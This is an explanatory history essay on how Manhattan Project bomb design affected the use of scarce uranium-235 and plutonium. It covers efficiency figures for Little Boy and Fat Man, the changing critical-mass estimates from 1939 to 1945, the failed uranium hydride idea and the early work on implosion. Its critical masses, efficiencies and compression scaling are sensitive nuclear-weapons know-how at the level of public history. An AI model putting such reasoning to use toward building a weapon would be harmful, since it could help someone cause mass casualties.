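# How better atomic bomb design stretched scarce fissile material

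## Fissile material, efficiency and the number of bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Very few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. The United States built its first bombs from two of them, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. From 1939, when a fission bomb first looked possible, until the early 1950s, when larger plants came into operation, the supply of fissile material limited how many bombs could be built. But designers at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that developed the bomb for the wartime Manhattan Project, found ways to get more weapons or larger explosions from the same amount of material.

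Both materials were hard to produce. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. The Manhattan Project built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to raise the share of uranium-235 and produce highly enriched uranium (HEU). Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned a little of the uranium inside them into plutonium. By the summer of 1945, neither site had produced much. A single uranium bomb used all the purified uranium-235 then available, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), and this alone ruled out a full-scale test before the attack on Hiroshima.

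### Why a bomb wastes most of its material

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape through the surface of the metal, or be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. In a small piece of metal, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A larger piece keeps more of them because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the amount of metal at which each fission causes, on average, one more. It depends on the metal's shape, surroundings and density, so compressing the metal lowers the critical mass.

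Above the critical mass, fissions multiply from one generation of neutrons to the next, and most of the energy is released in the last few generations. That energy heats the metal and makes it expand, so neutrons escape more easily through the widening gaps between nuclei, and the multiplication stops. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, described efficiency as the ratio of the speed at which neutrons from the first fissions cause further fissions to the speed at which the bomb flies apart. The first bombs flew apart before most of their fissile material had fissioned. Because the last generations release so much of the energy, holding the material together slightly longer can raise the total by a large factor.

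Yield is the total energy of the explosion, expressed in kilotons (kt), or thousands of tons of TNT. Efficiency is the share of the fissile material that actually fissions. For plutonium, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, link the two in one line:

yield = mass of plutonium × efficiency × 18.2 kt per kilogram

A kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 kt of energy if it fissions completely, and a kilogram of plutonium releases nearly the same amount. The large differences between early bombs came from how much of the material fissioned.

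Wartime designers used two methods to bring a bomb above the critical mass. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, each too small to sustain a chain reaction alone. An implosion bomb surrounds a core with conventional explosives, which squeeze it to a higher density. The gun is simpler, but it was too slow for Hanford's plutonium. That plutonium contained traces of the isotope plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and would have started the reaction before the pieces came fully together. Little Boy, dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, was a gun-type uranium bomb. Fat Man, dropped on Nagasaki three days later, was a plutonium implosion bomb.

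### Three measures of what design achieves

Three quantities are needed to keep account of what a better design gains.

- *Kilograms per weapon* is the fissile material that one bomb contains.
- *Kilotons per kilogram* is the bomb's yield divided by that amount.
- *Weapons per month* is the monthly output of fissile material divided by the kilograms per weapon.

Dividing a stock of fissile material by the amount used in one bomb gives its weapon equivalent, the number of bombs of that design the stock could arm. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructed the flows of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium from declassified graphs. In this reconstruction, by the end of 1945 Oak Ridge had shipped about 257 kg of HEU, enough for four Little Boys, and Hanford had separated about 102 kg of plutonium, enough for 16 Fat Men. The plutonium figures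 are rougher because Wellerstein read them from a barely legible microfilm scan.

These measures need not move together. If a new design doubles a bomb's yield with the same amount of material, kilotons per kilogram double, but the plants still produce enough material for only the same number of bombs each month. If designers use half as much material again to get twice the yield, kilotons per kilogram rise by a third, while weapons per month fall by a third. A design that halves both the material and the yield doubles the number of bombs without changing kilotons per kilogram.

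Smyth noted that the energy released per kilogram increases with the size of the bomb, so a designer who cared only about kilotons per kilogram would tend toward a few large weapons. But Smyth also gave a reason to prefer more, smaller bombs, which is that the destruction per unit of energy probably falls as an explosion grows. Choosing the best size therefore required judgment, some of it military.

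These ratios are easy to confuse with yield per kilogram of the whole bomb, including the explosives and casing, which writers on nuclear weapons often use. By that measure, Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, found almost no difference between the first two bombs: about 0.003 kt per kilogram for Little Boy and 0.004 for Fat Man. Implosion needed heavy equipment to compress Fat Man's small core. Yield per kilogram of bomb matters a great deal for delivery, but it can't be used to work out how many bombs a plant can supply.

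### Little Boy and Fat Man

Measured by fissile material alone, the two bombs were far apart.

| | Little Boy | Fat Man |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | 64 kg of HEU | 6.2 kg of plutonium |
| Yield | about 15 kt | about 20 kt |
| Kilotons per kilogram | 0.23 | 3.2 |
| Share that fissioned | about 1.3% | roughly 15 to 21% |
| Bombs per month at the output of fall 1945 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Fat Man used about a tenth as much fissile material by weight as Little Boy and gave about 14 times as much energy per kilogram. The last row of the table combines each design with plant output. Between early September and early December 1945, Oak Ridge shipped about 36 kg of HEU a month, and in October Hanford separated about 20 kg of plutonium. Hanford's plutonium weighed little more than half as much as Oak Ridge's monthly HEU but was enough for more than five times as many bombs. Wellerstein estimates that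 a program with only gun-type bombs would have waited about two months between bombs and could not have had a second Little Boy before mid-September 1945. A straight line through the same shipment figures puts that second bomb nearer the end of September.

Little Boy contained 64 kilograms of uranium and yielded 15 kt. Fissioning one kilogram releases 17 kt, so somewhat less than one kilogram fissioned. Wellerstein puts the bomb's efficiency, the share of its uranium that fissioned, at about 1.3%. The metal was only about 80% uranium-235, so about 1.7% of that isotope fissioned.

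Published efficiency figures for Fat Man vary more, partly because the yield itself is uncertain. Wellerstein gives an efficiency of around 15% for a yield of around 20 kt, while other histories give 21%. RERF, the foundation in Japan that studies the survivors' health, reports 21 ± 2 kt for Nagasaki, based on tests of the same type of bomb. The first of those tests was Trinity, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Selby and colleagues at Los Alamos reanalyzed 13 samples of the glass that Trinity's fireball made from desert sand. They measured stable atoms left by decayed fission products and estimated the yield at 24.8 ± 2 kt, compared with the official 21 kt. If all the energy came from 6.2 kg of plutonium, a yield of 21 kt implies an efficiency of about 19%, and 24.8 kt implies about 22%.

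But not all of the yield came from the plutonium, because some of the natural uranium in the heavy shell around the core fissioned too. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, cite earlier modeling that attributes 14.5 kt of Trinity's 21 kt, or 69%, to the plutonium and 31% to the shell. On that division, only about 13% of the plutonium fissioned. Their own measurements, on four purchased pieces of the glass, gave 9.1 ± 4.5 kt, which they interpret as the plutonium's part alone. This supports the modeling only loosely, since the top of their range falls just short of 14.5 kt. They acknowledge that one of their simplifying assumptions makes the result too low.

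An efficiency figure for Fat Man therefore means little without a yield and a statement of which material's fissions it counts. This matters less for questions of supply. Natural uranium was cheap compared with plutonium, so it is reasonable to divide the whole yield by the scarce 6.2 kg of plutonium, as the table does. The resulting 3.2 kt per kilogram would rise to 4.0 if the higher Los Alamos yield also applied to Nagasaki.

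### Why a kilogram of one is not a kilogram of the other

Fat Man used a different material, plutonium, which took more effort to make, so the table does not show that implosion made bombs ten times cheaper.

The difference in cost between HEU and plutonium is difficult to establish. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending through December 1945 of about $1,005 million for the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and $390 million for Hanford. Divided by what each site had produced by then, this comes to about $3.9 million per kilogram of HEU and $3.8 million per kilogram of plutonium. The two figures nearly match only because of the cutoff date. Most of the money had gone into construction, and the plants kept running. By the end of 1946, the cumulative output of HEU had more than quadrupled, while that of plutonium had grown less than threefold. A planner needs the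 cost of one more kilogram, but Wellerstein (2013), in a comment on *The price of the Manhattan Project*, explained that nobody really kept track of such figures.

Histories of the postwar program estimate that a gram of plutonium cost four to eight times as much to produce as a gram of uranium-235. If so, Fat Man's 6.2 kg of plutonium cost as much as 25 to 50 kg of uranium-235, compared with the roughly 51 kg in Little Boy. The tenfold saving in weight was therefore at most a twofold saving in cost, and there was almost no saving at the upper end of the estimate.

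The pattern is similar for raw uranium, of which Fat Man took between about one and three times as much as Little Boy. The encyclopedia article *Manhattan Project feed materials program* gives 8,300 kg of natural uranium for one Little Boy and about 24,000 kg for one Fat Man. The Fat Man figure agrees with the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, which gives about 4,000 pounds of uranium for each pound of plutonium. The Little Boy figure looks like a minimum, because 8,300 kg of natural uranium contains only about 58 kg of uranium-235, and the plants would have had to recover well over four-fifths of it. Another published estimate is that a ton of uranium yields eight times as much uranium-235 as plutonium, which would raise Little Boy's requirement to about 25,000 kg, close to Fat Man's.

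Weight is still a useful measure within one material, because a kilogram of plutonium or uranium saved in one bomb can be used in the next. Comparing amounts of plutonium with amounts of uranium also requires their prices or rates of production.

### With the plants fixed

If Oak Ridge and Hanford had kept running at a constant rate, with no new reactors or enrichment plants, how many times more weapons could the United States have made from their output by improving bomb design?

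Complete fission would release about 17 kt per kilogram of uranium-235 and 18.2 kt per kilogram of plutonium, which sets an upper limit on the yield from a given amount of material. Little Boy achieved about one-seventieth of this limit, and Fat Man between one-sixth and one-fifth. No bomb can reach the limit because every bomb flies apart first, but the gap shows how much room there was for improvement, most of it in the use of uranium. The number of weapons has no such simple limit. It depends on how small a core can be and still explode usefully, and on whether designers use an improvement to make bigger explosions or more bombs.

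How far better design could stretch fissile material matters because making the material took most of the Manhattan Project's money. According to Wellerstein, some 80% went to the plants that made it and 4% to Los Alamos. In dollars of the time, that was about $1.6 billion for Oak Ridge and Hanford together and $74 million for the design laboratory. A design that doubled the number of bombs from a fixed flow of material would have added as many bombs as a second Oak Ridge and a second Hanford. How far ideas can replace an expensive physical input also matters outside weapons, and people now argue about it in the case of computing power in AI research. The 1940s offer unusually good figures for studying the question, but the plants changed too, so any count of bombs mixes the designers' gains with those of the people who ran the reactors and enrichment plants.

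## Estimating the critical mass, 1939 to 1944

Planners had to know how much uranium-235 or plutonium a bomb would need before they could decide how large to build Oak Ridge and Hanford. Until October 1944, Los Alamos had no spheres of enriched uranium metal with which to measure the critical mass, so physicists had to calculate it from the behavior of single nuclei. Their estimates for uranium-235 ranged from 600 grams to several tons.

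Correcting an estimate of the critical mass does not change how much uranium a bomb needs, but the estimate helps planners decide whether a bomb looks feasible and how large a plant must be to supply one before the war ends. A heavy shell around the core does save material, because it scatters escaping neutrons back and cuts the critical mass by somewhat more than half. Many wartime estimates were for a bare sphere without a shell, so reductions in them reflected better knowledge.

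### From tons to 600 grams

Before the war, physicists discussed critical masses measured in tons. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939 – 1945)* (Gottstein, 2016), Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, traced these estimates to simple random-walk theories. A neutron zigzags through metal, and a full explosion takes about 80 generations of fissions. The theories required a sphere large enough to hold a neutron's descendants through all 80 generations, which would weigh a ton or more. This requirement is much too strict, because the reaction can grow even if more than half of the neutrons escape.

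A second reason for pessimism was that even a large block of ordinary uranium will not sustain a chain reaction, because collisions inside it slow the neutrons to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them. A bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235, which nobody had yet separated in visible amounts.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham in England, published a formula for the critical mass in 1939 but put no numbers into it. Around February 1940, his colleague Otto Frisch asked him what would happen with a large amount of pure uranium-235 (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). They wrote up their answer for the British government the next month. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) put the critical mass at about 600 grams and suggested 1 kg as a suitable size for a bomb.

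The modern value is 46 kg, nearly 80 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Their main error was in the fission cross section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron for fission. Physicists measure it in barns, and one barn is roughly the cross-sectional area of a uranium nucleus. Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision between a fast neutron and uranium-235 would cause fission, and they assumed 10 barns. The modern figure is 1.2. With a larger cross section, neutrons travel a shorter distance before causing fission, so the critical sphere is smaller. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, even a modest error in the cross section changes the critical mass a great deal.

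Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suggests that a measurement made in Paris influenced Frisch and Peierls. It gave a cross section of 10 to 11 barns, but this covered all neutron collisions in natural uranium, most of which cause no fission. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends their choice of cross section as not unreasonable at the time, while *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) objects that the value was twenty times the fission cross section then known.

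A guess based on the available measurements would also have been wrong. Merle Tuve, a physicist in Washington, had already measured fission in natural uranium, and his result implies a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, a third of the true value. With that value, the formula Los Alamos later used gives a critical mass of more than 500 kg, which would have made a bomb look far less practical than it was. Frisch and Peierls made a larger error, but their estimate led others to consider the idea.

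### The reviews of 1941

The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, was a member. He knew from Tuve's result that 10 barns was far too high, but he suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, so he organized new measurements at Liverpool with Frisch's help.

By the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee thought 9 kg the most likely critical mass and gave 43 kg as a pessimistic figure. For the 9 kg estimate it assumed a cross section of 2 barns and three neutrons per fission, both too high. For the pessimistic figure it assumed 1.5 barns and 2.5 neutrons, which gave a result within a few kilograms of the modern value. In its report that July, the MAUD Committee (1941) planned on a bomb containing 25 pounds (about 11 kg) of uranium-235, close to its 9 kg estimate.

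American physicists were less sure. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), led by the physicist Arthur Compton, put the mass needed for an explosion between 2 kg and 100 kg. It attributed the wide range to the lack of separated uranium-235. Experimenters could bombard only the natural mixture and could not tell which isotope had split. The cross section of uranium-235 was about 3 barns if that isotope accounted for almost all the fissions they saw, but it might be as low as half a barn if uranium-238 had contributed. The committee thought 3 barns more probable, but the true value is closer to the lower figure. Compton asked Gregory Breit and J. Robert Oppenheimer to look at the problem again, and in February 1942 they arrived at 5 kg.

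### Why better theory turned 200 kg into 60 kg

In March 1943, as Los Alamos was opening, a summary by the physicist Richard Tolman gave critical masses of 30 ± 15 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and 10 kg for plutonium, with a range of 5 to 20 kg. According to Mark Chadwick, none of the other project documents he discusses gives numerical errors for a critical mass. The plutonium figure was very close to the modern value, and the modern uranium value is just above the top of Tolman's range. Physicists had expected plutonium to need less material than uranium-235. In December 1940, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather, working in Cambridge, England, predicted that its critical radius would be considerably smaller.

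Oppenheimer, now the laboratory's director, presented two estimates of uranium's critical mass at its first conference that April. From the same nuclear data, a simple form of diffusion theory gave 200 kg and a more exact theory gave 60 kg.

Diffusion theory assumes that each neutron moving through metal takes so many short steps that only the average drift matters, as with dye spreading through water. This works well deep inside a large body but is inaccurate near a surface. In a critical sphere of uranium-235, no neutron is ever far from the surface, because the radius is only about twice the distance a neutron typically travels before a collision deflects it.

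The simple theory also assumes that the density of neutrons falls to zero at the edge of the metal, although many neutrons are still crossing the edge on their way out. It therefore overestimates how many neutrons a sphere of a given size loses, which makes the calculated critical radius too large. The more exact theory, as Bethe summarized it at the conference, places the point of zero density some distance outside the metal. This reduces the critical radius by about 30%, and therefore the critical mass by nearly two-thirds.

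Oppenheimer's estimate of 60 kg was partly luck. Mark Chadwick put Oppenheimer's listed numbers back into the formula and got 77 kg, so Oppenheimer probably made an arithmetic error. His value for the fission cross section was also too high and his number of neutrons per fission too low, but these two errors largely canceled.

### Measurement replaces calculation

To get better data, the laboratory brought in dismantled accelerators from four universities, and its experimenters learned to work with extremely small samples. By 1945 they had cut the uncertainty in the fission cross section from at least 25 to 50% to between 5 and 10%. Even so, their data from spring 1945 give a critical mass of 66 ± 14 kg, slightly further from the true value than Oppenheimer's lucky estimate of 60 kg. Nearly half of the overestimate came from the formula, which gives 55 kg even with today's data.

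Metal from Oak Ridge and Hanford made much better estimates possible. Plutonium spheres became available from about February or March 1945, and larger uranium spheres followed the first small ones in April. Experimenters could expose a piece of metal too small to sustain a chain reaction to a neutron source and measure how strongly it multiplied the neutrons. The multiplication rises steeply near the critical mass, so they could estimate that mass from a series of measurements. Frisch, by then at Los Alamos, took part in this work, some of which was dangerous. For a bare sphere of uranium-235, the experiments gave an estimate of 50.8 ± 2.5 kg, only 9% above the modern value.

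By then the designers had done most of their work on both bombs from calculation alone. After the metal arrived, physicists could still use the nuclear data to simulate arrangements that nobody had built.

| Date | Estimate | Critical mass (kg) | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Random-walk theories | several thousand | Much too strict a condition for a chain reaction |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 | Fission cross section about eight times too large |
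| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, likely | 9 | Cross section and neutrons per fission both too high |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, pessimistic | 43 | Nearly correct data |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 | Measurements on natural uranium only |
| March 1943 | Tolman | 30 ± 15 | A survey of existing knowledge |
| March 1943 | Tolman, for plutonium | 10 (5 to 20) | The same survey |
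| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, simple theory | 200 | Too many neutrons lost at the surface |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, better theory | 60 | Two errors in the data that largely canceled |
| Spring 1945 | Calculation from Los Alamos data | 66 ± 14 | Much better data, approximate formula |
| 1945 | Experiments with metal | 50.8 ± 2.5 | Extrapolation from pieces below the critical mass |
| Today | Simulation checked against experiment | 46 | Modern nuclear data |

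All rows except Tolman's second are for uranium-235.

### What the estimates decided in Britain and the United States

The least accurate British estimate of the critical mass, by Frisch and Peierls, had the greatest effect. They estimated that a plant of about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing enough for a 1 kg bomb would take ten days, while producing the true critical mass of 46 kg would take 15 months. The shorter time made it seem possible to build the bomb for use in the current war. Frisch and Peierls feared that physicists in Germany might have the same idea, and they took their memorandum to the head of their department. He forwarded it to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare, and this led to the creation of the MAUD Committee.

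The MAUD Committee still recommended going ahead after it raised the likely critical mass to 9 kg, 15 times the original figure. It admitted it was unsure of the critical size but thought it very unlikely that an error would be large enough to invalidate its conclusions. It proposed a plant, costing about £5 million, that would produce 1 kg of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month. If it had based the plan on its pessimistic estimate of 43 kg, the same plant would have needed six weeks to produce a single critical mass. A bomb would still have been possible, but the committee would have had to offer the government far fewer bombs or ask for a much larger plant.

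This report, which estimated the critical mass at about 10 kg, helped the American effort "turn the corner," according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leading science administrator, also credited the physicist Ernest Lawrence's proposal to use plutonium.

The National Academy of Sciences estimated the critical mass at 2 to 100 kg, but held that the exact size was not of major importance because a larger bomb would also be more destructive. Its committee was considering the total destruction a given amount of uranium-235 could cause, so the number of bombs it was divided among mattered little. The committee estimated that wrecking Germany's military and industrial targets would take 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235, and that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million.

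According to *The Manhattan Project*, a group of theorists led by Oppenheimer at Berkeley concluded in the summer of 1942 that a bomb would need about twice as much material as physicists had thought six months earlier. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the project that fall, asked its scientists how accurate their estimate was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50%. In a recollection reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Groves described his horror when they replied that it was good to within a factor of ten, which was too wide a range for sizing a factory.

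In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, the Military Policy Committee (December 1942) raised its estimate of the bomb's size from 5–10 kg to 15–25 kg. Its estimate of the energy released per kilogram had hardly changed, so the larger bomb would also release more energy, equal to perhaps 12,500 tons of TNT instead of 5,000. But the committee saw little military value in the increase. It wanted one very powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others, and for that purpose the larger critical mass "runs up the size and cost of the plants." The expected number of weapons per month had fallen, and the committee cared more about that than about the energy released per kilogram.

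The British and American plans show how much of the higher cost came from the critical mass. Both called for a diffusion plant producing about 1 kg of uranium-235 a day. The British expected three bombs a month from it, while the American plan called for 25 kg a month, or one bomb of the larger size. The revised bomb size therefore cut the expected number of bombs from the same plant by more than half.

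But the estimated price of that plant had also risen, from £5 million (about $20 million at the time) to $150 million, for reasons unrelated to the critical mass. Most of the increase was due to engineering. The Military Policy Committee gave another reason for its higher total of about $400 million. It had hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two but had dropped only one.

### The warning of July 1943

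The estimate rose again while Oak Ridge was under construction. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would require three times more fissile material than previously estimated, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Even if the electromagnetic separation plant worked as planned, it might not produce enough uranium-235 in time.

Lawrence, whose laboratory had developed the electromagnetic process, immediately pressed for more and better equipment. Los Alamos had almost no uranium-235 when it made its estimate, and Groves suspected that it might later lower the figure. He nevertheless agreed to an extension that doubled the size of the electromagnetic complex, one of the largest industrial projects of the war. *The Manhattan Project* records that he reported the decision to the Military Policy Committee on September 9.

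Bethe's estimates also rose sharply that year. Using a lower number of neutrons per fission, he calculated a critical mass of 83 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and 31 kg for one of plutonium, about twice Oppenheimer's April figure for plutonium. Both estimates were much too high. Mark Chadwick says the mood at Los Alamos swung between depression and elation as such figures rose and fell.

Oppenheimer's warning itself held up better. If he was comparing with the 15 to 25 kg of December 1942, three times as much would be 45 to 75 kg, and Little Boy eventually used 64 kg. The extension was also useful because the first four separation units did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and produced much less than planned. Since Little Boy took all the purified uranium-235 that Oak Ridge had supplied, a smaller complex would probably have delayed the bomb.

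### Heisenberg's contradictory figures

Germany also had a uranium project, but it is harder to judge because the evidence conflicts about what its leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, believed about the critical mass. On August 6, 1945, British intelligence was secretly recording Heisenberg and nine colleagues at an English country house when news of Hiroshima arrived. Heisenberg doubted that the bomb was nuclear because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, reminded him that he used to speak of 50 kg.

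Other evidence points to a smaller figure. An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in the spring of 1942, which historians tend to attribute to Heisenberg, gave a critical mass between 10 and 100 kg. That June he reportedly told Field Marshal Erhard Milch that a bomb able to destroy a large city would be about the size of a pineapple. Eight days after Hiroshima, he gave his fellow internees a lecture with a correct theory of the bomb.

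Bethe concluded from the two tons that Heisenberg was still relying on the prewar figure and so could not have worked seriously on a weapon. Gottstein, who writes in Heisenberg's defense and spent 20 years at the institute he directed after the war, thinks Heisenberg had made only a rough estimate and had forgotten it by 1945. Gottstein also reports a more elaborate theory, that Heisenberg gave an outdated figure to keep his knowledge as a bargaining chip. That theory is hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's lecture a week later, unless he thought he had nothing left to bargain with once the second announcement that evening had confirmed a uranium bomb.

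Of the smaller figures, only the range of 10 to 100 kg comes from a document written before the German government decided not to attempt a bomb, and the document's authorship is uncertain. If officials took it seriously, they had almost the same information as the Americans, whose Academy had given 2 to 100 kg a few months earlier. Gottstein attributes the German decision to the enormous industrial effort and the years that producing the material would take. On that account, the United States went ahead and Germany did not because the two governments differed over what their industries could build in wartime, and the critical mass had little influence. It would have mattered much more if Heisenberg had really been thinking in tons, since no country could have hoped to separate that much uranium-235 during the war.

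### Uranium hydride, a saving that failed

In 1943 Los Alamos also studied a way to lower the critical mass. Edward Teller, one of its theorists, championed a core of uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. Hydrogen slows neutrons, and a fully slowed neutron is several hundred times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus than a fast one. A hydride core could therefore sustain a chain reaction with less uranium-235 than a pure metal core, so the same enrichment plant could have supplied more bombs.

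However, slower neutrons also take longer to reach the next nucleus. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated the extreme case, in which hydrogen slows the neutrons fully. The chain reaction then grows tens of thousands of times more slowly than with fast neutrons, and the uranium flies apart after releasing only about as much energy as ordinary explosives. Hydride slowed the neutrons less, but still enough to make the bomb very inefficient. In 1944 Conant forecast a yield of about 1 kt, a fifteenth of what Little Boy later gave. Hydride would have allowed more bombs per month, but with much less energy from each kilogram of uranium. Los Alamos had given up the idea as a wartime weapon by early 1944.

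Teller remained interested. In 1953 a new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested two devices that combined enriched uranium with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The designers expected at least 1.5 kt from the first and 0.5 kt from the second. Each yielded about 0.2 kt, and the first explosion left the bottom third of its test tower standing.

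## Implosion and the choice of a cautious design, 1943 to July 1945

Unlike better estimates of the critical mass, implosion could reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb needed, because squeezing the metal lowers its critical mass. Los Alamos began work on implosion in 1943 as a minor experiment and soon came to see it as a way to save material and time. By the summer of 1944 the laboratory depended on it, because Hanford's plutonium was useless in a bomb without it. The design that Los Alamos tested in July 1945 was less efficient than others its theorists had studied, but it released four to five times the predicted energy.

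### Why compression saves material

The average distance a neutron travels through metal before it strikes a nucleus is inversely proportional to the metal's density. Squeezing the metal to twice its density packs twice as many nuclei into each cubic centimeter, so the neutron travels half as far on average.

Whether a sphere can sustain a chain reaction depends on how large it is compared with this distance. Take two spheres of the same metal, one of them twice as dense and half as wide as the other. A neutron leaving the center of either sphere is equally likely to hit a nucleus before it reaches the surface, so the same share of neutrons escapes from both. The critical radius is therefore also proportional to 1/density. The mass of a sphere is its density times its volume, and the volume grows with the cube of the radius, so:

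critical mass ∝ density × (1/density)³ = 1/density²

Doubling the density halves the critical radius, which reduces the volume of the critical sphere to an eighth and its mass to a quarter. Doubling is only an example and not a figure for any weapon. The rule is exact for a bare sphere squeezed evenly, or for a sphere surrounded by a shell if the shell becomes denser in the same proportion.

When a sphere of fissile metal doubles in density, its radius shrinks by only about a fifth, but the average distance a neutron travels between collisions falls by half. The sphere is then nearly 60% larger relative to that distance, so fewer neutrons escape. Without any added metal, compression can therefore bring a piece that could not sustain a chain reaction far above the critical mass.

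Designers could use this gain either to put less material in each bomb or to keep the same amount and start the explosion further above the critical mass. In the second case, the metal has to expand more before the reaction stops, so more of it fissions.

### From side project to promised saving

In the United States, the idea of implosion probably goes back to Richard Tolman, according to *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (Chadwick and Chadwick, 2021). Oppenheimer's theorists paid it little attention when they met at Berkeley in 1942. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer began working on it at Los Alamos in April 1943, a project that *Manhattan*, the US Army's official history, calls a "dark horse" (Jones, 1985). He ran small experiments with few experienced staff and little enthusiasm from his colleagues.

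Peierls, who led the laboratory's theoretical work on implosion from 1944, recalled that implosion was originally conceived as a very fast way to collapse a hollow shell of metal into a critical mass. Compression played little part in the idea at first, and physicists noticed only later that the metal would also become much denser.

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and an expert on shock waves, did most to change the laboratory's view. Jones dates his arrival at Los Alamos to midsummer 1943, while *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a history of the laboratory's computing, dates his interest in implosion to that fall. Von Neumann calculated that if the metal moved inward much faster, a bomb would need less fissile material, which could also be considerably less pure. He and Teller realized that the higher speed would compress the metal. Teller compared this to the iron in the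 Earth's core, which enormous pressure has made denser, even though solid metal hardly seems to compress in ordinary experience.

Both savings were valuable in 1943, when Oak Ridge and Hanford were still under construction and the chemists at Los Alamos were struggling to purify their samples. If a bomb needed less material, the plants could supply the first one sooner. Oppenheimer and the laboratory's governing board expanded the implosion program that fall. In February 1944 the Military Policy Committee told President Roosevelt that there was a fair chance of a first bomb late that year if a process that used a minimum amount of material succeeded.

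Planners were also considering how much yield they would give up for more bombs. Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, told Groves in a May 1944 letter that implosion might, with luck, provide a bomb of 1 kt or more by the end of the year (National Security Archive, 1944). The laboratory's instructions set 1 kt as the minimum yield, but Parsons added that they would need changing if it became possible to make three or more 0.5 kt bombs by the date of one probable 10 kt bomb. Three such bombs would together release only 15% as much energy as the large one, so Parsons clearly saw value in having more bombs.

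### Plutonium-240 makes implosion a necessity

While implosion's savings in fissile material were still unproven, Los Alamos could rely on the gun design. It gave first priority to a plutonium gun, which had to be faster than a uranium gun. The ordnance engineers reasoned that a gun fast enough for plutonium would certainly work for uranium too.

In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240. Stray neutrons from plutonium-240 would set off a gun-type bomb too early, and the metal would fly apart after releasing very little energy.

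Physicists had known for some time that reactors would make some plutonium-240, but not how much. In the spring of 1944 the first plutonium arrived from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, and measurements at Los Alamos confirmed that it contained the isotope. They also indicated that Hanford's plutonium would contain far more. According to Jones, Hanford's plutonium would give off several hundred times more neutrons than a plutonium gun could tolerate.

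The plutonium-240 could be removed with the electromagnetic process that Oak Ridge used for uranium, but building a new plant for this would have delayed a plutonium bomb by many months. On July 17, 1944, Oppenheimer, Groves, Conant and other leaders met in Chicago and agreed to stop work on the plutonium gun at once. Implosion brings the material together much faster than a gun does, so stray neutrons were unlikely to start the chain reaction too early.

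Oppenheimer then reorganized the laboratory around implosion. Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push* explains that if implosion failed, Hanford's plutonium could not be used in the war, and the project would have to rely on uranium and the less efficient gun design. According to *Trinity by the Numbers*, by the summer of 1945 the project expected to have enough uranium for one bomb but enough plutonium for several.

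Groves estimated the difference in an August 1944 progress report to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. If implosion worked as hoped, he expected 5 to 11 bombs between March and June 1945 and another 20 to 40 by the end of the year, for a total of 25 to 51. If the project had to rely on the gun alone, the first bomb would not be ready until August 1, 1945, and only one or two more would follow that year.

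Much of this difference came from being able to use plutonium at all, and only part from using each kilogram better. Because of the plutonium-240 problem, extra plutonium could not add a single bomb until the designers had solved implosion, whereas the supply of enriched uranium limited the number of uranium bombs.

### The expected saving shrinks

The experiments went badly through the rest of 1944, with slow progress toward a shock that would squeeze the core evenly from all sides. Because of the poor results, Groves and Conant decided in December to reserve uranium-235 for the gun, which was almost certain to work. Every uranium bomb would therefore still take 64 kg from Oak Ridge, without the larger saving that implosion had promised, at least for the time being.

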